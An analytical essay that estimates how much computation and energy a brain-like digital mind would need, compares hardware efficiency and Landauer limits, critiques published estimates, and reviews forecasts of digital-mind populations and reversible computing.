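*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) separates the energy a neuron uses to compute from the energy it uses to communicate. Roughly, a neuron computes when it combines its inputs and determines when to fire, and it communicates when it sends the resulting spike to other cells. A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These figures are for energy in the form of ATP, whereas the usual 20 watts is the energy in the glucose the whole brain consumes.

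This division depends on what counts as computation. Someone who treats the whole network as the computer could include the spikes that connect its parts, just as a supercomputer's power rating includes the links between its chips. But even on their narrow definition, Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. At that rate, 0.1 watts supports around 3 × 10^11 bits per second in the entire cortex.

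Sandberg reaches a similar number by a different method. In a network of neurons, many past states can lead to nearly the same present state, so information about the past gradually disappears. Monteforte and Wolf measured this loss in a simple mathematical model and found that each neuron lost about one bit per spike. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses about 10^11 bits per second. Erasing that many bits at the Landauer limit takes about 3 × 10^-10 watts, so a 20-watt brain would be nearly 11 orders of magnitude above the minimum. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound. It covers only the information in spikes, and a bit lost from a spiking network isn't the same as a FLOP needed to simulate it.

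### The claim that the brain is almost perfectly efficient

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, argue almost the opposite, that the brain's power consumption for computing and communication is only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, an efficiency of 79%. If they are right, evolution could hardly make the brain more energy-efficient, and any irreversible computer at body temperature that erased bits at the same rate would need nearly as much power.

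They don't measure how many bits the brain erases. They propose that the brain stores information in repeating patterns of spikes, and estimate from this theory that it performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They then assume that each operation erases 128 bits, enough for two 64-bit numbers. The calculation is

6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 2.97 × 10^-21 joules = 2.37 watts

and they compare the result with an estimated 3 watts for the brain's computing and communication. The table repeats their calculation with other assumptions.

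| Assumed FLOP/s | Bits erased per operation | Landauer minimum | 3 watts divided by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 128 | 3.8 watts | 0.8 |
| 6.24 × 10^18 | 128 | 2.37 watts | 1.26 |
| 1.72 × 10^18 | 128 | 0.65 watts | 4.6 |
| 10^15 | 128 | 0.4 milliwatts | 8,000 |
| 10^15 | 8 | 0.02 milliwatts | 130,000 |

In the first row, the brain would use less energy than physics allows, so a slightly higher guess would have made Ma and Guo's theory impossible. The third row uses their own lower estimate, which comes from a different way of counting operations. The last row uses Carlsmith's preferred values, which make the brain 100,000 times less efficient than Ma and Guo claim.

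The figure of 6.24 × 10^18 is uncertain by a large factor. It matches the result of Ma and Guo's formula if the brain cycles through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds and that memory holds 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, their highest estimate. Their conservative estimate is about 900 times smaller, and would reduce the number of operations and the minimum power by the same factor. The 128 bits are also hard to justify, since estimates of a real synapse's precision are below eight bits, and Ma and Guo say their model brain isn't well suited to floating-point arithmetic.

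Their argument that closeness to the limit supports their theory is circular, because the number of operations comes from that theory. Their minimum of 2.37 watts also fits badly with Levy and Calvert's audit, because it is 24 times the power that Levy and Calvert attribute to computation in the cortex.

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) also places the brain at the Landauer limit, with an argument involving single protons tunnelling inside ion channels. Counting such tiny events as operations makes the brain look far more efficient than counting spikes does.

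### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar mistake in the other direction. In a 2015 essay, he argued that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's power consumption. A brain uses about 10 watts, so he concluded that computers would have to become 10^12 times more efficient to match it. That would take 40 doublings, or 120 years at one doubling every three years.

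Sandberg replied by working out the value of C this implies. The average computer at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most published estimates for the brain. If C is 10^15, the same computers would need only 25 megawatts, and reaching 10 watts would take about 21 doublings of energy efficiency. Sandberg also cited a doubling time of 1.57 years instead of three. Together, the two changes shorten the wait from 120 years to about 33.

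He concludes that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy they need "will give you any answer you want". Ma and Guo multiply an assumed number of operations by the minimum possible energy per operation, which makes the brain look nearly perfectly efficient. Krauss in effect multiplied an assumed number by the energy ordinary computers use per operation, which made matching the brain look hopeless. The limit method avoids this error because it starts from the brain's measured power consumption and assumes a number of operations only when it converts erasures into FLOPs.

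The same error can affect judgements about single synapses, including one of Sandberg's. He supposes that simulating a synapse with the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, notes that this is only 17 times below his Landauer limit for each synapse, and remarks that synapses are "actually fairly computationally efficient". But 1.2 million FLOP/s is the computation needed to run one particular model on a computer. With Izhikevich's simpler model, the same synapse looks about a hundred times less efficient.

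Krauss's figure is also out of date because hardware has become more efficient. At Sharma's value for the energy efficiency of AI chips in 2026, even 4 × 10^20 operations per second would take 400 megawatts, which is about what a large data centre uses and 25,000 times less than Krauss expected.

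## Power and memory per mind on real hardware, and how many minds by 2050

The power a mind draws is C divided by the hardware's efficiency, η, which varies several hundredfold among machines in use today. Most of that variation comes from the precision of the arithmetic and how much of the chip's capacity a program can use.

### Peak efficiency

Chip makers advertise a peak speed, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is working all the time. Shiller lists peaks for two of Nvidia's AI chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Dividing them by the chips' power (700 and 1,000 watts) gives these efficiencies, in operations per joule:

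| Bits per number | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not available | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 8 | 6 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^12 |
| 16 | 3 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| 32 (rounded before multiplying) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| 64 | 9 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 |

Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, because shorter numbers take fewer transistors to process. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers is far less efficient than this pattern suggests, because few AI programs use it and Nvidia therefore gives it little space on the chip.

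These figures are generous even as peaks. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, half the table's figure. The table assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. This helps only if half of a model's numbers are zero in a regular pattern.

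Sharma's 8-bit and 4-bit peaks for the B200 are about double Shiller's. They look like a mistake, because they make the chip five times as efficient at 8 bits as at 16, while Sharma expects a factor of two to four. This affects his comparison with Nvidia's 2026 chip, the R200, which he puts at about 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule. The R200 is less efficient than the B200 by his figures, but about 40% more efficient if Shiller's figure for the B200 is right.

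### Why real programs fall short of the peak

The arithmetic units often wait for numbers to arrive from memory. In one second, a B200 can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes from its memory and perform 9 × 10^15 8-bit operations. Keeping its arithmetic units fully used therefore takes more than 1,000 operations per byte read. A language model generating text for one person does only two operations per one-byte parameter.

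Suppose Llama 3 405B writes 100 tokens per second for a single user and stores each parameter in one byte. The arithmetic would use less than 1% of one B200's computing capacity. But the chips have to read all 405 gigabytes of parameters for every token, which takes the full memory bandwidth of five B200s. If those five chips draw five kilowatts, they perform about 1.6 × 10^10 useful operations per joule, hundreds of times below their peak efficiency.

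Companies avoid most of this waste by serving hundreds of people at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it in every conversation. Some energy is still lost because chips have to exchange data, they sit idle when few people are using them, and the building needs cooling. Sharma's figure of 10^12 operations per joule is meant to allow for these losses. He describes it as roughly a tenth of the B200's 16-bit peak, though it is a quarter according to his own table. It seems a reasonable round number for a popular language model.

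### From C to watts

The table shows how much power a mind would draw at three hardware efficiencies. The lowest is the supercomputer El Capitan's result on a standard 64-bit benchmark, and the highest is the B200's 4-bit peak. The last column uses Shiller's electricity price of about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| C (operations per second) | At 6 × 10^10 per joule | At 10^12 per joule | At 1.8 × 10^13 per joule | Electricity per year at 10^12 |
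|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 170 watts | 10 watts | 0.6 watts | $18 |
| 10^15 | 17 kilowatts | 1 kilowatt | 56 watts | $1,750 |
| 10^18 | 17 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 56 kilowatts | $1.75 million |
| 10^22 | 170 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts | 560 megawatts | $17.5 billion |

A year's electricity for a mind running at 10^15 FLOP/s would cost less than many people earn in a month, though the chips would cost extra. At 10^22, the roadmap's figure for a model with full electrical detail, one mind would need ten gigawatts, the entire capacity that Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI, aims to build by 2029.

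Even when people agree on C, the choice of column can change the estimated power per mind by a factor of about a thousand. In a discussion of *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, an essay about forecasting human-level AI, its author started from Carlsmith's 10^15 and took an efficiency of 5 × 10^9 operations per joule from a list of supercomputers. That gave 200 kilowatts per mind, or about $20 an hour in electricity. A commenter objected that Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, could do more than 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 250 watts.

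The author guessed that precision explained a little of the gap and the kind of work explained most of it. AI chips are built to multiply large matrices, which lets them reuse each number many times, whereas the supercomputer figure better reflects arithmetic on arbitrary numbers fetched from memory. The author accepted that the AI chip was the better guide. That seems right for a mind built like a language model, but an emulation has to look up synapses scattered all over its memory, so the more pessimistic supercomputer figure could be closer.

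### The memory an emulation needs

For each synapse, a program has to store its strength and which neuron it leads to. Sharma cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues as finding 4.7 distinguishable strengths, but the study found 4.7 bits, which is about 26 strengths. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so the wiring takes far more memory than the strengths. Each synapse therefore needs about five bytes, not counting any memory for learning or for the delays between neurons. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a brain needs between 5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 bytes. Sharma uses 10^15 bytes per brain.

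Suppose an emulation needs that much memory and 10^15 operations per second, and that 10^14 spikes arrive at its synapses each second. If the program reads ten bytes for each arriving spike, it has to read 10^15 bytes per second. Here is how many B200s it would take to meet each requirement:

| Requirement | Needed for one emulation | One B200 provides | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (8-bit operations per second) | 10^15 | 9 × 10^15 | 0.1 |
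| Reading from memory (bytes per second) | 10^15 | 8 × 10^12 | 125 |
| Storage (bytes) | 10^15 | about 2 × 10^11 | about 5,000 |

Memory is the bottleneck here, as Zanichelli and colleagues conclude for mammal-sized brains in general. The figure of 125 is optimistic because chips read memory in blocks, and most of each block would go unused if the required synapses were stored far apart.

Five thousand B200s at full power would draw five megawatts, compared with the one kilowatt in the earlier table, so a gigawatt data centre would hold 200 emulations instead of a million. In practice the chips would be idle nearly all the time and would draw much less. The operators could also run the emulation faster, since the machine has enough memory bandwidth for about 40 times human speed, if the chips could pass spikes to each other quickly enough. Dividing five megawatts by 40 gives about 125 kilowatts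 for the equivalent of one mind at human speed, which is still more than a hundred times the one kilowatt based on arithmetic.

Solid-state drives would store the data more cheaply, but even a good one can do only a few million scattered reads per second, and the emulation needs 10^14. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would need a thousandth as many reads per second, so drives are more practical for very slow minds.

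It may be better to build chips with more memory and less arithmetic, or to run many copies of one person. Copies start with the same wiring, so they could share most of their stored data until they had learned different things. Conversations with a language model already share almost all of their data. A few B200s can hold all the parameters of the Llama model, and each extra conversation adds only its own text and some working data. Memory is therefore mostly a problem for emulations, particularly emulations of many different people.

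### How much better chips can get

According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year. If that growth continued, Sharma's 10^12 operations per joule in 2026 would become 2 × 10^13 in 2035 and 3 × 10^15 in 2050.

The trend probably can't last that long with conventional chips. Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors represent bits by charging and discharging. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), an Epoch AI paper, estimates the least energy such a chip could use per operation by adding the energy needed to switch transistors, the energy needed to charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to current that leaks through transistors even when they are off. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, this leaves room for about a 200-fold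 improvement. At 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in 16 years, or by about 2039 counting from 2023.

A 200-fold improvement on Sharma's figure would give 2 × 10^14 operations per joule. A mind that needs 10^15 operations per second would then draw five watts, a quarter of what a brain uses. A mind that needs 10^18 would draw five kilowatts, and one that needs 10^22 would draw 50 megawatts.

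Sandia's *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a talk from the American national laboratory, suggests less room for improvement, putting conventional CMOS only about a factor of ten from its ultimate limits. This figure is for energy use in the devices themselves, while Epoch AI's is for whole arithmetic operations, so better circuit design might explain part of the difference. The talk also puts the practical minimum energy for an 8-bit arithmetic operation at about what a brain uses each time a synapse fires. If one such operation can do the work of one arriving spike, conventional chips could roughly match the brain's efficiency but not go far beyond it.

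Speed per chip has a limit too. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* projects that chips based on today's kind of transistor will reach at most 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second in single precision (ordinary 32-bit arithmetic). The B200's higher figure of 9 × 10^15 is for 8-bit arithmetic on circuits specialised for matrices. Much of the recent progress in AI chips has come from such changes rather than from smaller transistors. Designers can't repeat them indefinitely, since they have already gone from 32 bits to 4.

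Forethought estimates that technology approaching the Landauer limit could bring the total improvement in energy efficiency to about a millionfold. A mind running at 10^15 operations per second would then draw about a milliwatt. This would require hardware other than conventional CMOS.

### How much computing exists now

Shiller uses chip sales to estimate the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations per second for 2025. Nvidia had announced orders for over 3.5 million chips of its latest generation, which includes the B200, and Shiller guesses that these were about 60% of the world's AI chip output. His estimate counts about one year's production and leaves out older chips. Sharma used data-centre electricity to estimate 2 × 10^21 to 10^22 operations per second for 2024.

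Shiller's figure is a peak and Sharma's allows for losses, so the two aren't directly comparable, even though they look close. Shiller's figure also matches what about 5.8 million chips could do at the B200's 32-bit speed. If minds can run on 8-bit numbers, as Carlsmith guesses, the same chips could do four times as many operations. Neither estimate is a count of actual machines, and Shiller points out that chip makers don't fully disclose what they produce.

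For 2030, Sharma uses an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will draw about 110 gigawatts. He assumes AI's share of their computing will rise to between 20% and 60%, and estimates 10 to 100 million brain-equivalents. His inputs give only two to five million if C is 10^16, his central value. Getting a result within his stated range requires a C of 10^15.

Sharma also calculates how many brain-equivalents the whole planet could support. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. At 2026 efficiency, all of it would run two billion brain-equivalents at his central C, and 1% would run 20 million. He then considers a civilisation with 10^16 watts, his round figure for the sunlight reaching a planet. 1% of that would run ten billion brain-equivalents, about one for each person alive. Sharma concludes that energy doesn't currently limit machine thinking, because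 people use only a tiny fraction of their energy for computing and could use more.

Better chips would have much the same effect as more energy. Sharma estimates that giving each of ten billion people one brain-equivalent in 2035 would take half of today's energy with chips ten times as efficient as in 2026, 5% with chips a hundred times as efficient, and 0.5% with chips a thousand times as efficient. If efficiency grows 40% a year, chips would become ten times as efficient by about 2033 but a hundred times as efficient only around 2040. A thousandfold gain exceeds the Epoch AI study's estimated limit for CMOS.

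### Shiller's supply model for 2050

Shiller projects the world's AI computing capacity to 2050 in five scenarios, which differ in how much computing a dollar buys and how much the world spends on AI chips each year. He assumes that most chips last five to eight years, so once production stops growing, total capacity levels off at seven or eight years' output.

| Scenario | Computing per dollar | Yearly production, in dollars | Total in 2050 (operations per second) | Power needed (gigawatts) |
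|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | unchanged | unchanged | 10^23 | 50 |
| Rather conservative | 4 times | 3 times | 2 × 10^24 | 230 |
| Moderate | 16 times | 10 times | 3 × 10^25 | 900 |
| Rather optimistic | 64 times | 25 times | 4 × 10^26 | 2,800 |
| Highly optimistic | 512 times | 50 times | 3 × 10^27 | 2,800 |

(Shiller's totals are up to 2.4 times what these factors would give, which makes little difference here.)

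The last column is an added check. It starts from the B200's 32-bit efficiency, assumes that energy efficiency improves as much as computing per dollar, and leaves out cooling. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3,400 gigawatts. Each of the optimistic scenarios would use more than 80% of that if the chips ran constantly. The highly optimistic one would also require chips to improve 512-fold, more than twice the limit in the CMOS study.

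Shiller is less worried about power. He thinks the world could supply enough power for 10^23 to 10^24 operations per second even without much better chips, and that engineers would respond to a shortage by making chips more efficient. He also regards his scenarios as lower bounds in one respect, because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware design.

He then guesses what share of the computing will run digital minds. His range is 0.001% to 10%, and he considers 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible. The low end would fit a world where digital minds are a niche product, perhaps supervising specialised tools that do most of the work. Much of the world's capacity may also sit unused, for example in phones that need it for a few seconds an hour. The high end would make sense if imitating human brains were one of the best ways to build capable AI.

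Finally, Shiller divides by C. Besides Carlsmith's 10^15, he considers 10^14 for the parts of the brain a mind needs, and 1.4 × 10^12 for a language model with 7 billion parameters. He thinks future AI systems probably won't be modelled on biology, so language models may be the better guide. Current language models are not very mind-like by his criteria, but he suspects this is due more to how companies design and train them than to a lack of computing power. The table shows some of his results for 2050, with an added column for 10^18.

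| Scenario and share for minds | C = 1.4 × 10^12 | C = 10^15 | C = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative, 0.001% | 740,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Moderate, 0.01% | 2.3 billion | 3.3 million | 3,300 |
| Moderate, 0.1% | 23 billion | 33 million | 33,000 |
| Highly optimistic, 10% | 2 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^8 |

Shiller treats the two middle rows as intermediate cases. They give between about 3 million and 20 billion minds running at once in 2050 and, under the same assumptions, between 60,000 and 400 million in 2030.

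### Shiller's demand model

Shiller also comes at the question from the other side, by asking how many digital minds people would want. He goes through possible products one by one. Some are social, such as virtual friends, tutors and robot pets. Others do work, as assistants, employees or researchers. The most speculative have lives of their own, such as "simulants" that live in a virtual world for people to watch or study. For each product he estimates when it might first become viable, how many potential customers it has and how many of them would adopt it. Adding up the products gives these totals:

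| Year | Median | Mean | High (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 250 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 560 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The mean for 2050 is nine times the median because a few unlikely outcomes involve enormous numbers of digital minds. At the median, the population is mostly social products such as friends, assistants and video-game characters. Employees, researchers and simulants account for much more of the mean. Someone who already has a virtual friend has limited use for ten more, but a company or government might find work for any number of AI researchers, and nothing obvious limits the number of simulants.

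Shiller is unsure whether AI workers would count as digital minds. Companies may find that AI workers don't need personalities, and may prefer not to sell something that looks like a slave. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether customers like their software to resemble a person.

The totals are rougher than they look. Adding up the products' medians doesn't give the median of the total, and with distributions this lopsided, the sum is usually too low. The total in the high column is too high, because every product would have to reach its upper limit together. Shiller acknowledges that the products aren't independent, since one AI system might serve as a friend, secretary and therapist.

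### Whether computing would be the limit

Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that demand will matter more. His median estimates of supply and demand in 2050 are close when C is the smallest value he considers. At that value, the moderate scenario with a 0.01% share supplies 2.3 billion minds, compared with demand for 1.3 billion. With C at 10^15, the same hardware runs only 3.3 million minds.

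The demand model includes minds that are switched off most of the time, while the supply model includes only those running at a given moment. If all 1.3 billion minds were active for six hours a week, as Shiller assumes for virtual friends, about 48 million would be running on average. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would need 0.15% of the computing in the moderate scenario. More would run at busy times of day, but there would be enough computing for even several times that number.

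If all 12 billion minds in the mean estimate ran continuously, they would need more than a third of the moderate total at the same C. If C is 10^18, even the 48 million would need one and a half times all the AI computing in the world. Shiller's conclusion therefore holds for minds that need about as much computing as a language model, or as Carlsmith's brain estimate, but not for detailed emulations, which he isn't trying to forecast.

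He also expects supply to respond to demand. If tens of billions of AI employees were doing useful work, companies might well spend $5 trillion a year on chips to run them. But people won't necessarily use spare computing power to run more minds. They could run larger models or let existing ones think for longer, even when the extra benefit is small.

### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, for *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people how soon digital minds might appear and how quickly they might multiply. The group included researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers, cognitive scientists and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined digital minds more narrowly than Shiller, including only computer systems capable of subjective experience. They also told participants to consider only digital minds whose welfare capacity, meaning the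 capacity to have a life that goes well or badly, was at least roughly that of a typical human.

The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that somebody will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. The participants then had to assume that the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimate how long the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would take to match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers suggest that it could match that of a billion humans within five years.

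If each of those minds were equivalent to one person and ran continuously at 10^15 operations per second, a billion of them would need 10^24 operations per second. In Shiller's moderate scenario, that is more than all the AI computing in the world in 2030, 13% of it in 2035, and about 4% in 2040. An explosion that fast in the early 2030s would therefore require minds that use far fewer than 10^15 operations per second, or a far larger share of the world's chips than Shiller thinks likely. Fewer minds with more welfare capacity each could also reach the total, but most participants doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first ten years.

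Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds important or likely. They put more weight on the participants' reasoning than on the numbers. The forecast of rapid growth is also conditional on a first digital mind by 2040, which the median participant thought less likely than not.

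## Reversible machines, low temperatures and the disposal of entropy

Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit, so a computer can get more computation out of a joule either by erasing fewer bits or by sending its waste heat somewhere colder, which lowers T. Either would raise η, but both take extra hardware or time, which the formula for N does not include.

### Computing without erasing

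Landauer thought that a computer that never erased anything would be useless, because its memory would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed how to get rid of them without erasing them. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until everything except the copy is back in its original state.

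Suppose a computer has to work out 7² + 5². It starts with the two inputs and four registers, each of which stores one number and is set to zero. It adds 7² to the first register, which then holds 49, and 5² to the second, which then holds 25. It adds both results to the third register, which then holds 74, and copies the 74 into the fourth. It then undoes the first three steps by subtracting 49 and 25 from the third register, 5² from the second and 7² from the first, which returns all three to zero. No step erases information, because the computer still has the numbers it needs to reverse what it just did. Resetting the first register to zero without using the 7 would have erased information. The procedure takes seven operations instead of three and uses three extra registers.

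Longer programs have more intermediate results to keep. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, treat a program as a chain of states, each computed from the one before, and study which ways of finishing with only the last state left use the least energy. The table applies their rules to a program with four steps. The last step writes directly into the output, so no separate copy is needed.

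| Method | States held at once | Reversible operations | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every state, then undo | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Undo early and recompute later | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Undo two states and erase one | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Erase each old state immediately | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Recomputing saves a lot of memory in long programs. Each extra saved state doubles the length of program that a computer can run without erasing, but nearly triples the number of operations. With Bennett's recursive method, a program with a million steps needs only 21 saved states but takes about 3.5 billion operations, more than 3,000 for each original step.

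Whether this is worth doing depends on how much energy an erasure takes compared with a reversible operation. If an erasure takes less, undoing anything wastes energy. Suppose it takes eight times as much, and the computer can hold four states. The most energy-efficient way to run a long program is to advance four steps reversibly, erase one old state, and repeat. This takes 4.25 times the energy of a reversible operation per step, compared with 9 times for erasing every state.

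Suppose a brain emulation's state takes up 10^15 bytes and the program updates it every millisecond. With about a dozen copies of the state, the computer could run roughly one subjective second reversibly, using 58 operations for every ordinary one. It would then erase the copy left over from the start of that second, which takes at least 23 microjoules at room temperature. If C is 10^15 and each operation erases 512 bits, an ordinary computer at the Landauer limit would use about 1.5 millijoules over the same second. The reversible method saves energy only if each of its operations loses less than about a sixtieth of the energy an ordinary one does. Undoing the intermediate results within each step would take still more operations. The method also needs a dozen times as much memory, which was already the bottleneck for emulations.

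### What a reversible computer still loses

Some erasure is unavoidable. A mind that keeps taking in new sights and sounds must either store them in blank memory or erase some of the old ones to make room. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper about computing in the very distant future, that preparing a blank bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

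Correcting errors also requires erasure. Heat occasionally flips a bit, and a computer that corrects the mistake is left with a record of the error, which it must eventually erase to reuse the memory. Lower temperatures and heavier bits make errors rarer but do not eliminate them.

The third loss is friction. In principle, a computer could run without it. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed one in which perfectly hard billiard balls perform logic operations by colliding on a frictionless table. But Bennett calculated that even the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Earley concludes in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) that computing without any losses is practically impossible, although a designer can bring the loss per operation as close to zero as desired by running the computer slowly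 enough.

Practical designs therefore need a push to keep them moving forwards. According to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, the entropy this releases per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. An electrical circuit shows why. Moving a charge Q through a resistance R in time t takes a current of Q/t, and the heat released is

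(Q/t)² × R × t = Q²R/t

Taking twice as long halves the heat.

### More hardware, running more slowly

Suppose each device performs r operations per second and loses a × r joules on each one, where a is a constant that depends on the design. Its power is then a × r². For M devices,

P = M × a × r²

so each runs at r = √(P / (M × a)), and together they perform

M × r = √(M × P / a) operations per second.

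On ordinary hardware, operations per second equal power times efficiency, and efficiency is a property of the chip. The efficiency of a reversible machine also depends on how much hardware shares the available power. If the power is fixed, a hundred times as many devices each run at a tenth of the speed and together do ten times as much. Doubling the power without adding hardware increases operations per second by only about 41%.

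An operator with a hundred times the hardware could spread each mind over ten times as many devices and run ten times as many minds at human speed. That works only if the mind's computation divides into parts that can run in parallel. Much of the brain's computation does, since billions of neurons work at once and each is very slow compared with a chip. The operator could instead keep each mind on the same amount of hardware as before and run a hundred times as many minds at a tenth of human speed. This gives the same total subjective time without dividing each mind's work any further.

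A subjective year takes the same energy at any speed on ordinary hardware, but on reversible hardware a mind running at a tenth of human speed uses a tenth of the energy per subjective year. It also occupies its hardware for ten years for each subjective year. In his blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson argues that a civilisation short of usable energy might want to run its computers slowly to save energy in this way.

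The best speed depends on prices. If a device costs h dollars per second to own and energy costs p dollars per joule, an operation costs

h/r + p × a × r

The total cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, so an operator who wants the most computation per dollar spends as much on energy as on hardware. If hardware became cheaper, the operator would run minds more slowly to save energy, whereas cheaper energy would make it worth running them faster.

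Slowing a device down eventually stops saving energy, because some losses continue however slowly it works. Transistors leak current, and stored bits develop errors that need correcting. If a device performs r operations per second and loses e joules per second this way, each operation uses a × r + e/r joules, where a × r is the loss that grows with speed. The total is lowest at r = √(e/a), and running any slower uses more energy per operation. Bennett and colleagues describe the same trade-off between friction and errors, and note that it sets a best speed if energy is scarcer than hardware.

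Heat removal also favours reversible computers. A computer's heat has to leave through its surface, so the speed of an ordinary computer at its cooling limit grows with the square of its radius. In a reversible computer, M grows with the volume and P with the surface area, so its speed, which is proportional to √(M × P), grows as the radius to the power 2.5. Making the machine ten times as wide increases its speed about 320 times, compared with 100 times for an ordinary machine. Building on work by Michael Frank, Earley shows that no design can scale better. The advantage shrinks for machines of astronomical size, because a large enough one would collapse under its own gravity unless its builders spread the mass out.

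### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Chips could benefit from reversible design long before they reach the Landauer limit. Most of the energy in an ordinary chip goes into charging wires and transistors, and the chip turns it into heat each time it switches them. An adiabatic circuit, the usual design for reversible chips, raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charging energy to the power supply for reuse.

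JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, recommended reversible computing in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have since made test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). The paper also notes that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and that the only saving is the returned energy that the power supply recovers and reuses.

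The best-known company in the field is Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded and where Frank works. In May 2025, Kahn reported in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* that Vaire claimed a 50% energy saving in initial tests. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* attributes the same percentage to computer simulations of one circuit, run before the company had its first physical chip. The chip it later tested, Ice River, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is about 1.4 times as much computation per joule, or one year's progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for ordinary AI chips.

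Peddie's April 2026 industry profile, *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early chips as proof of concept rather than commercial products. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A 30% energy saving on a test chip is weak evidence for that, though it does show that a working circuit can recover some of its energy.

AI suits such chips because much of its arithmetic can run in parallel. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's energy use to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work for half the power. The formula above gives the same result when M is doubled. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that slow chips may need less cooling, which would let engineers pack them closer together.

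But the trade depends on plenty of cheap, compact hardware. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design for a very large AI computer, rules out Vaire's approach because the resonators Vaire uses to recycle energy can be 34 micrometres across, which is enough space for tens of thousands of modern transistors. If reversible chips stay that bulky, the extra hardware could cost more than the energy it saves.

### Waiting for a colder universe

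The energy needed to erase a bit also depends on the temperature of the place where the entropy ends up. Putting a computer in a refrigerator therefore doesn't help, because the refrigerator has to pump the entropy out into a room at 300 kelvin. Erasing the bits cold and then pumping out the entropy takes at least as much energy as erasing them at 300 kelvin.

Empty space is the coldest place that is easy to find, with radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 3 kelvin. A computer that released its heat there could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one in a warm room. But it would need an enormous radiator, because cold objects radiate very little. Radiating one gigawatt at 4 kelvin takes about 9 × 10^13 square metres, a sixth of the Earth's surface.

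Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose saving energy until the universe is colder, when each joule can erase more bits. The background radiation cools exponentially as the universe expands. This cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, when the background falls below the faint, permanent radiation, at 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, that the accelerating expansion produces. That is about 10^30 times colder than space today, which gives their multiplier of 10^30.

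Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations have claimed their territory and then gone dormant until the universe gets cold. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season.

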